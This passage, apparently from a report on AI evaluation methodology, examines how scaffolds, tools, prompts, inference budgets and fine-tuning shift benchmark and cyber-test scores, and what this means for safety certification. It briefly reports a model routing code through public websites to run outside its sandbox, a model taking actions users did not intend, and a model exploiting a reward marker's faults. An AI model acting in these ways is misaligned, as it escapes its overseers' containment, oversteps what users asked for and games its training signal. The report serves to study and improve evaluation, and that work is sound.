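Much larger effects appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player chooses one action at a time without being told the rules or the goal. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve every game on first encounter, but the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.5%.

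The scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the scorer divides the number of actions a typical good human takes by the number the AI system takes, then squares the result. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system that keeps forgetting what it has learned therefore scores low, even if it eventually completes the level.

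In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at these games. After each move, the official scaffold discarded the private reasoning the model had written before making it. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early observations.

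OpenAI switched on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called *compaction*, summarised the old part of a long record instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. With these settings, the model also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

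OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the organisers later found a similar effect. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, they tested it with two scaffolds on the semi-private set, a collection of unpublished games. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting the record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

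| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

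The fair comparison is at maximum effort, where the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. The widely reported 99.9% was the best of six runs. Its lead over the other runs may well be luck, since ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affected the score. The better scaffold also cost less at every effort level, so this gain, unlike many others, did not come from spending more on computation.

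The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra come from different sets of games, and it is not clear which set is harder. The launch paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but the current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Readers can therefore learn from the size of each model's own gain, but not from comparing the 38.3% with the 98.6%.

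### Removing obstacles and adding skill

A change of scaffold mattered a lot here but little in METR's tests. The main reason seems to be that some scaffolds remove an obstacle, while others are meant to add skill.

Lost memory is an obstacle, because a model that works out how a game behaves and then loses its reasoning will score low however good the reasoning was. A scaffold that preserves the reasoning lets the model use an ability it already has, without adding any knowledge of the game. The repair to the imaginary model Heron's scaffold, which had been losing information from long outputs, also removed an obstacle. An obstacle can hide almost any amount of ability, so removing it can produce an enormous gain, but it can be removed only once. METR's simple scaffolds already kept a usable record, ran the model's commands and returned the results, so Claude Code and Codex had no comparable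 fault to repair.

A scaffold adds skill when its designers write their own knowledge of a task into it, for instance as a strategy or a fixed procedure. The gains can be just as large but are less dependable. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that hand-built scaffolds do not carry over to unfamiliar games. That may be too strong. Neither game is among the three that the paper says the researchers worked from, so the scaffold seems to have transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another.

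The two are not always easy to tell apart. A to-do list might help a model remember its plan, or it might impose a way of working that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The 97.1% score reflects the absence of obstacles as much as it reflects skill, since a model that could not read the grid or issue valid moves would not have scored so highly with any strategy.

Obstacles are the easier problem for an assessor because they are faults in the test. A sufficiently careful assessor can look for them by reading transcripts and checking what an ordinary customer's set-up provides that the test does not. Skill is harder to anticipate because it depends on what somebody later learns about a particular task. The Duke scaffold is too narrow to be a good measure of general intelligence, but that would matter little to a group that cares about a single kind of attack, since its scaffold does not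 need to work on anything else.

### Did the score come from the model or the scaffold?

OpenAI believes the original test understated its model's capability. It trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning during a task, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that discards the reasoning therefore measures a set-up that few customers would choose. OpenAI says another public benchmark had earlier given surprisingly low scores for the same reason, because the testers' generic scaffold discarded the reasoning.

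Constantin (2026) takes the opposite view in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, arguing that the 99.9% is a property of the whole system and should not be credited to the model. Constantin's best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Constantin is right that the score belongs to the system, but the title overstates this. The Provider Adapter stores and summarises what the model has produced and contains no knowledge of the games, so a model that could not work out the rules would have had nothing useful to store. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same kind of help, though on different games. The ability to solve the puzzles was in Astra's weights, but the model could use only part of it without a memory.

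At the launch, the organisers planned to keep scaffolds off the official leaderboard and give every model the same short prompt, because they thought a truly general system should not need task-specific help. They wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the human ingenuity that had gone into a scaffold. ARC Prize now reports labelled results for both scaffolds, using the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

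According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but rejects scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

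Clear harness labels matter because people quickly drop them. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and the 99.9% from the Provider Adapter. Astra's best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, still a huge improvement over its predecessor.

It is also hard to compare the models fairly with people. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the organisers had reason to keep the models' set-up minimal. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and the original scaffold did not let GPT-5.6 Sol do that. In an experiment with a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, Astra had an advantage over the testers because it could write and run code. In one maze game it wrote a navigation program, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC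 Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Safety decisions should normally use the higher score. Any customer can switch on OpenAI's two settings, so if Astra crosses a danger threshold only in the Provider Adapter, its users can still get it to cross that threshold. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but a certificate based on it would have left out more than a third of the score Astra could reach.

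### Tools

Developers sometimes run the same test with and without tools, which gives a cleaner comparison than most scaffold studies. Anthropic's system card reports such comparisons for several models, all at maximum effort.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1, without → with tools | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: hard questions from many fields | 60.9% → 65.0% | 57.8% → 63.8% | 56.6% → 63.6% |
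| Chartography: reading specialised charts | 42.6% → 86.2% | 36.6% → 84.2% | 29.6% → 83.0% |
| BenchCAD: writing code that reproduces a pictured machine part (1 is a perfect match) | 0.437 → 0.843 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 |
| GDP.pdf: professional questions about long documents | 85.4% → 85.1% | 82.7% → 87.1% | 83.4% → 85.5% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 could search the web and run code. On the other tests, it had a computer with standard software and an image-cropping tool. With these tools, its score roughly doubled on charts and machine parts, rose slightly on the exam and did not rise on the documents. On research-level mathematics, the closely related Mythos 5.1 rose from 91.3% to 93.9%.

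A model reading a value off a chart at a glance has to guess at distances, but with tools it can enlarge the relevant part and measure them. On machine parts, it can render its code as an image, compare the image with the original, and correct the mistakes. The documents apparently contained little that the model could not already read, and tools help less when the difficulty of a question lies in the reasoning.

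Tools also changed how the models compared. On charts, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by about 3 with them. On machine parts, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were nearly level without tools, but Opus 5 was far ahead with them. Assessors therefore can't safely test a model without tools and add a standard number of points to account for them. Testing Opus 5 only without tools would have given a score of about 30% on charts, but a customer with an image cropper and some ordinary software could get 83%.

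These figures do not fully isolate the effect of tools, because a model with tools can look at an image many more times, and some of the gain may come from that extra computation. But Anthropic found that letting its models manipulate and crop images could be much more cost-effective than only letting them think.

Even the format of the input can affect a model's score. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a collection of old US Treasury documents as extracted text, and the model answered 67.1% of a set of hard questions about them correctly. Databricks, which created the test, gave the documents to the closely related Fable 5 as images, and the model scored 57.9%.

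A tool may also allow more than the assessor intended, so a list of a system's tools may not cover everything the system can do with them. Anthropic found in internal testing that a model with a tool for fetching any web address could route its own code through public websites. The code would then run outside the isolated computer and could make arbitrary web requests. Anthropic therefore restricted the tool to addresses already in the conversation, such as those in search results.

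### Prompts

Asking a model to reason step by step was once one of the most useful ways to improve its performance. According to the main estimates in Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey, it improved results on many tests as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold would have. Developers have since trained models to reason without being asked, so asking now helps less.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared telling models to think step by step with telling them to answer directly. Eight models answered 198 very hard science questions 25 times under each instruction. Among models without special training in reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most from thinking step by step, with its average score rising 13.5%. Among models trained to reason, o3-mini gained 2.9% and o4-mini 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost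 3.3%. The step-by-step instruction also made the reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer.

Even the other models' gains are partly due to the comparison prompt, which told them to answer directly and forbade any explanation. Someone who wanted a good answer wouldn't add that restriction. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction either way, many of the models wrote out some reasoning. Step-by-step prompts also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%.

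A prompt meant to help a model can lower its score. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang et al., 2026) tested three small models on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics, solved 83.8% when it received only the problem and 86.1% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". But when the prompt contained solved examples from GSM8k's training set, as in many official evaluations, its score never exceeded 74.2%. Examples that Mathstral had written itself did not cause such a drop, so the likely cause is the effort of imitating an unfamiliar style. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, gained more from the step-by-step instruction, rising from 67.3% to 81.4%.

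In the same experiments, one obstacle was the scoring. Given one solved example, Qwen 2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after a special marker, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final answer as a number. The model was solving the problems but not writing the marker. A score of 3% would make most people suspicious, but a scoring fault that lowered a score by 15 points could easily go unnoticed.

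Pushkin and colleagues warn that giving models solved examples in evaluations underestimates their abilities, and so exaggerates the gains from any new method compared with that baseline. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were old by 2026, so the exact figures are weak evidence about frontier systems. Wharton researchers tested another popular piece of advice, telling a model to act as a world-class expert. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they found no consistent gain in accuracy across six models, and in some cases a loss.

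Advice for the newest models suggests that old prompts can hinder them too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic advises developers to drop checking instructions written for earlier models, because they make Claude Opus 5 check its work too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section on outdated instructions, along with advice on choosing the level of effort and stopping the model from finishing too soon. This advice is more about managing how the model works than about making it more capable. An assessor who reuses last year's tuned prompt to keep results comparable may lower the new model's score.

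Good scaffolding, like good prompts, tends to be absorbed into later models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how step-by-step reasoning began as something outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and then reached the public inside the model o1. Similarly, earlier Claude models needed a complex framework with extra tools and data such as maps to play Pokémon FireRed, but Claude Fable 5 played through the game using only screenshots, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A scaffold that adds nothing to a new model may have become part of its training, and it could still add a lot to an older model that was certified without it.

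## How much does more computation at the time of use add?

A user can pay for more computation without changing the prompt, tools or scaffold, and can use it in three ways. The model can work for longer, by reasoning at length before it answers or by taking more steps on a task. It can attempt the same task many times from scratch, so that a person or a program can choose among the results. Or several copies of the model can divide the task and share their findings.

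A long attempt gives the model time to notice and fix mistakes. Separate attempts help more when the model tends to start with a bad idea and stick to it. Teams of copies of the model often do more to save time than to raise the score, as in Anthropic's experiment with rebuilding programs.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task in a single attempt, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

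1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts give 63%, and 250 give 92%.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Fresh runs of one model on one task meet this condition fairly well, because nothing carries over between runs. But the formula gives too high a figure when it is applied to an average over many tasks and success rates vary between them. Suppose a model has a 2% chance on half the tasks in a test and no chance on the other half. Its average is still 1%, but 250 attempts at every task will solve only about half of them, not the 92% that the formula gives.

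Real results look more like this mixed case. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of bugs from real software projects. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. If the model's chance of solving each problem had been 15.9% on every attempt, it would have solved nearly 99% of them within 25 attempts.

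To calculate such figures, researchers generate a large number of attempts, N, at each task and count how many, C, are correct. They then work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one correct one:

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct, averaged over all tasks. If one attempt in ten was correct, for example, a random five of the ten include it half the time, so pass@5 for that task is 50%. In many tests, pass@k rises by a roughly constant amount each time k grows tenfold, until it nears 100%. This makes sense if the tasks vary widely in difficulty, since each increase lets the model solve another group of them.

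Some tasks remain too hard for some models even with many more attempts. On a set of competition programming problems, eight Pythia models solved none, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000.

### Recognising a right answer

One success among 250 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Tests can often identify it automatically for computer code, and a proof checker can for formal proofs, but most other questions have no such check.

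Brown and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answer mathematical word problems. When the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share for which the system picked the right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, even with the best of three selection methods. These methods used majority votes, a second model's ratings, or both.

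Voting can't solve the hardest problems. If the model gives the right answer 1% of the time and the same wrong answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer will win no matter how many votes are added. A better rating model might do more. When the researchers read 105 solutions with correct answers to easier problems, over 90% had reached the answer by sound reasoning, so a good rating model would have sound reasoning to detect.

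Automatic checks have faults too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another. In the programming contest set, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that was supposed to be correct.

Newer models still benefit from being told when they are right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points if the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points if it wasn't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests, and fell most on medical questions, where models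 often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

A hacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked by seeing whether the intrusion succeeded, but failed attempts may alert the defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives this risk as one reason to measure how consistently a model can break into web applications. In biology, researchers may discover that an answer is wrong only after an expensive experiment, so a hundred attempts at a laboratory problem could take years.

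### Trading training compute for inference compute

AlphaCode, a system DeepMind built for programming contests, showed how far extra attempts could replace a bigger model. It could submit only ten programs per problem, but it generated up to a million. It discarded about 99% of them because they failed the examples in the problem statement. It then ran the rest on further inputs, grouped those that produced the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups.

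*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that, without the grouping step, a model with 9 billion parameters solved 16.9% of the problems with 1,000 programs per problem and 30.1% with a million. A 1-billion-parameter model with 10,000 programs solved 17.3%, slightly more than the 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000. The paper's curves show even a 300-million-parameter model exceeding 16.9% with a million programs. If the computation per program is proportional to a model's size, the 300-million-parameter model used about 33 times as much computation in total as the 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000 programs.

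For the 9-billion-parameter model, successive tenfold increases in the number of programs had diminishing returns, adding 5.7, 4.5 and 3.0 points. Larger models gained more from each increase, so a small model needs more and more programs to match a larger one.

Villalobos and Atkinson turned evidence like this into a rule of thumb in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, they expected each technique to reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. With AlphaCode, about 30 times more inference compute could replace ten times more training compute. Combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000. On tasks where answers are easy to check automatically, they thought a million times more inference compute could replace a thousand times more training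 compute.

Toby Ord used a similar rate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), where a tenfold increase in inference compute equals a 10^0.7-fold (about fivefold) increase in pre-training compute. At that rate, using 10,000 times more inference compute would match using about 630 times more pre-training compute. Ord noted that many techniques stop helping long before inference compute has grown that much, and that the benefit is greatest on tasks where a program can verify the answer or where people need a long time to think.

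*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results for many models. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300. The post's stated factor is 10^1.4, or about 25, but the two numbers differ by a factor of about 14. The difference in computation at the time of use was probably even smaller, because models with less training tend to be smaller and use less computation per token.

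The models compared came from different companies, so better data or methods may explain some of the gap. But the models with more training scored higher at every token budget, which suggests that extra inference can make up for only some of the missing training.

Running a cheaper model several times instead of a stronger model once can also save money. Brown and colleagues found that five attempts with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

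A company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to keep the cost of each answer low. The same model can therefore be more capable for a few people, including the company's own staff, who pay for more computation per answer.

### Reasoning effort in GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 Sol has six effort settings, from none to max, and defaults to medium, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. The July 2026 system card therefore plots the model's capability test scores against reasoning effort, where earlier cards might have given one number.

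The value of extra effort depends on the task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that the model's best score was 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional jobs. The model's lead over Claude Fable 5 implies a score of 51.9% at medium effort, so going above medium effort added less than 2 points.

Time made a bigger difference on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Sol succeeded on 24.9% of the tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit.

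More effort can also do harm. In a test where models had to improve another model's training, OpenAI found that higher effort sometimes made them focus too narrowly on the score, which lowered their performance. Sol was also more likely than its predecessor to take actions its users had not intended. OpenAI suspects this comes partly from Sol's persistence at the highest effort settings.

A further setting, ultra, has four copies of the model work in parallel by default. The announcement compares it with a single copy:

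| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp: finding obscure facts online | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding software flaws | 71.2% | 74.3% |

These gains look small partly because the scores were already high. On Terminal-Bench, ultra removed more than a quarter of the remaining failures. It also finished sooner but used more tokens.

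OpenAI treats all its capability results as lower bounds and warns that longer runs, among other changes, could reveal more capability. For its most severe category of cyber risk, it therefore ran searches lasting several days against widely used software. Sol found promising flaws but did not produce a complete attack of the most serious kind. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue rather than too narrow a search, so running more copies in parallel might not have helped much.

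### Token budgets in cyber tests

The best evidence on token budgets comes from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI and a security company called Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than tests usually allowed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

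Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long 289 cyber and software tasks take people with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to complete each one. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week of work would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

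A larger token budget also lengthens the time horizon. In AISI's cyber tests, the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an uncertain extrapolation, since AISI estimates that the longest task in that suite takes 12 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which is within the range of the tasks.

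The larger budget also made progress look faster. Over the past year, the trend in frontier models' horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. An assessor who uses the same small budget for every model may therefore underestimate the newest ones most. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were exceptions. They succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could add almost nothing to their scores on those tasks.

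### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models with far larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, adjusts for the very different sizes of the budget increases.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
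| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The paper describes the gains on both software tests as limited. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench was small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. In AISI's cyber exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it comes from only twelve problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

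Performance can level off because the model stops trying new approaches. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than 90% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a larger token budget would not have helped without a change of approach. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsuccessful runs ended because the tokens ran out. Performance can also level off near the top of the scale. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview stopped improving after completing most of the attack, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped at a low level.

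Splitting the budget across several runs sometimes helps a model that is stuck. With the same total budget, replacing one long run with ten shorter ones raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose by only 3 percentage points, and the three newest models did worse with ten short runs. These figures count a problem as solved if any run solved it, so they are most relevant to a user who can check the answers.

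Longer-term data shows no sign that the limits are disappearing. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before they stopped improving.

### Assessments with a fixed budget

The assessor of the imaginary model Heron allowed 500,000 tokens per exercise. Suppose that each doubling of this budget adds 3 points, a rate in line with the steeper tests in the table. A user who allows 100 times as many tokens doubles the budget about 6.6 times, which adds about 20 points. That takes Heron from 30% to the danger threshold of 50% and removes the whole safety margin, without any improvement to the model or its scaffold. AISI gives a steeper example, in which a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which is more than 5 points per doubling.

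A serious attacker can afford such spending on a valuable target. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A hundred times the average would be about $1,000 per attempt. An assessor, however, has to pay for the whole test. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, that would cost about $3,550 at $10 per run and $355,000 at $1,000.

Irregular suggests using the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to help choose a budget. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as money goes into runs the model has already ruined. AISI presents the budget with the lowest cost per success as a way to measure capability without overspending. That budget is a sensible guide to what ordinary users will do, but a poor upper limit for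 a safety test, because an attacker may be willing to pay ten times the lowest cost for one success.

Each further gain also costs more than the last. If every doubling of computation adds 3 points, gaining 3 points costs another $10 on top of a $10 run, but another $640 on top of a $640 run. This limits how much computation most people will buy, and it makes budget an important part of any estimate of who could misuse a model.

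Falling prices weaken that limit over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls about 73-fold per year, or 27-fold excluding one extreme group of results. Much of this fall comes from new, more efficient models, so the price of running a particular certified model may fall more slowly. The price of GPT-5.6 Sol's output fell by a third after its launch in July 2026, from $30 to $20 per million tokens. The supply of computation is also growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

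The number of attempts matters as much as their length. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task, an assessor who tries it five times will see no success 95% of the time. An attacker who can make 250 independent attempts, and can recognise a success, has a 92% chance of getting one. Measuring partial progress can help the assessor. AISI divides The Last Ones into 32 steps, and a model that often reaches step 30 probably has a real chance of finishing, even if it has never done so.

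## How much does further training add?

Further training changes a model's weights, so the developer does it once and everyone who runs the new version benefits. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts leave the weights unchanged, so users must spend the extra compute again on every task. After further training, a model that used to solve a problem in one attempt out of fifty may solve it nearly every time.

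### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write each answer, one token at a time. Pre-training works in much the same way, but with vastly more text of lower average quality. The drawback of fine-tuning is that somebody has to produce the good answers.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs only a way to mark answers. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a piece of code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a method called GRPO for its R1 models, which Guo, Yang and colleagues describe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In simplified form, it repeats four steps:

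1. The model answers the same question 16 times, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program works out each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The weights change so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

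If eight of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning in which a stronger model, the teacher, writes the worked examples. It is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid to develop a model that can solve such problems.

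### One base model, several finished models

DeepSeek created R1-Zero in January 2025 by applying reinforcement learning to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without worked examples. The model's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%.

Some of this gain comes from extra inference compute. During training the model began to write much longer answers, and its accuracy and answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length. An answer from R1-Zero therefore costs more than one from the base model.

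DeepSeek also made other models from the same base. V3 is the ordinary chat version. DeepSeek trained Dev1, an intermediate step towards R1, on a few thousand worked examples, made by tidying up R1-Zero's reasoning. R1 went through several rounds of both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: very hard science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
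| LiveCodeBench: programming problems | 36.2% | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| SimpleQA: obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.3% | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval: following exact instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: how often a judge model prefers the answers | 70.0% | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

No version is best at everything. R1-Zero has the highest science score, but it follows instructions poorly and sometimes mixes English and Chinese in one answer. R1 fixed most of these faults, but it scores 4 points lower than R1-Zero in science. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%. An assessor who tested only R1, the better product, would have underestimated what the same base model could do in science and mathematics.

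Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, so a few thousand examples were enough for most of R1-Zero's gain. DeepSeek could write those examples only because it already had R1-Zero.

The training helped most where a program could mark the answers. Guo and colleagues report that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, because those tasks took so long to mark that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them. DeepSeek used another model to mark helpfulness. In one such run, the rewards kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, because it was learning to exploit the marker's faults. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of reward to the last 400 steps. A program can easily check whether an attack on software works, so training is more likely to produce large gains in writing such attacks than in, say, planning a laboratory experiment.

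R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably took no more than a few percent of the compute used to pre-train its base model. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, they would have totaled 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the pre-training total. Each of these tokens takes more computation than a pre-training token because the model must generate it before training on it. The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek values at $202,000. Adding R1's own training and data brings the total to $294,000, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

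### A thousand examples

Imitation can cost even less. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025, *s1*) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for similar chips. Pre-training a frontier model takes millions of chip-hours, although frontier models are much larger than this one.

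| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With forced longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500: competition mathematics | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

To force longer reasoning, a program added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it continue and often correct a mistake. AIME has 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is only two more problems solved. The rise from 26.7% to 50.0% is seven more, and this gain is more credible because scores also improved on the two larger tests.

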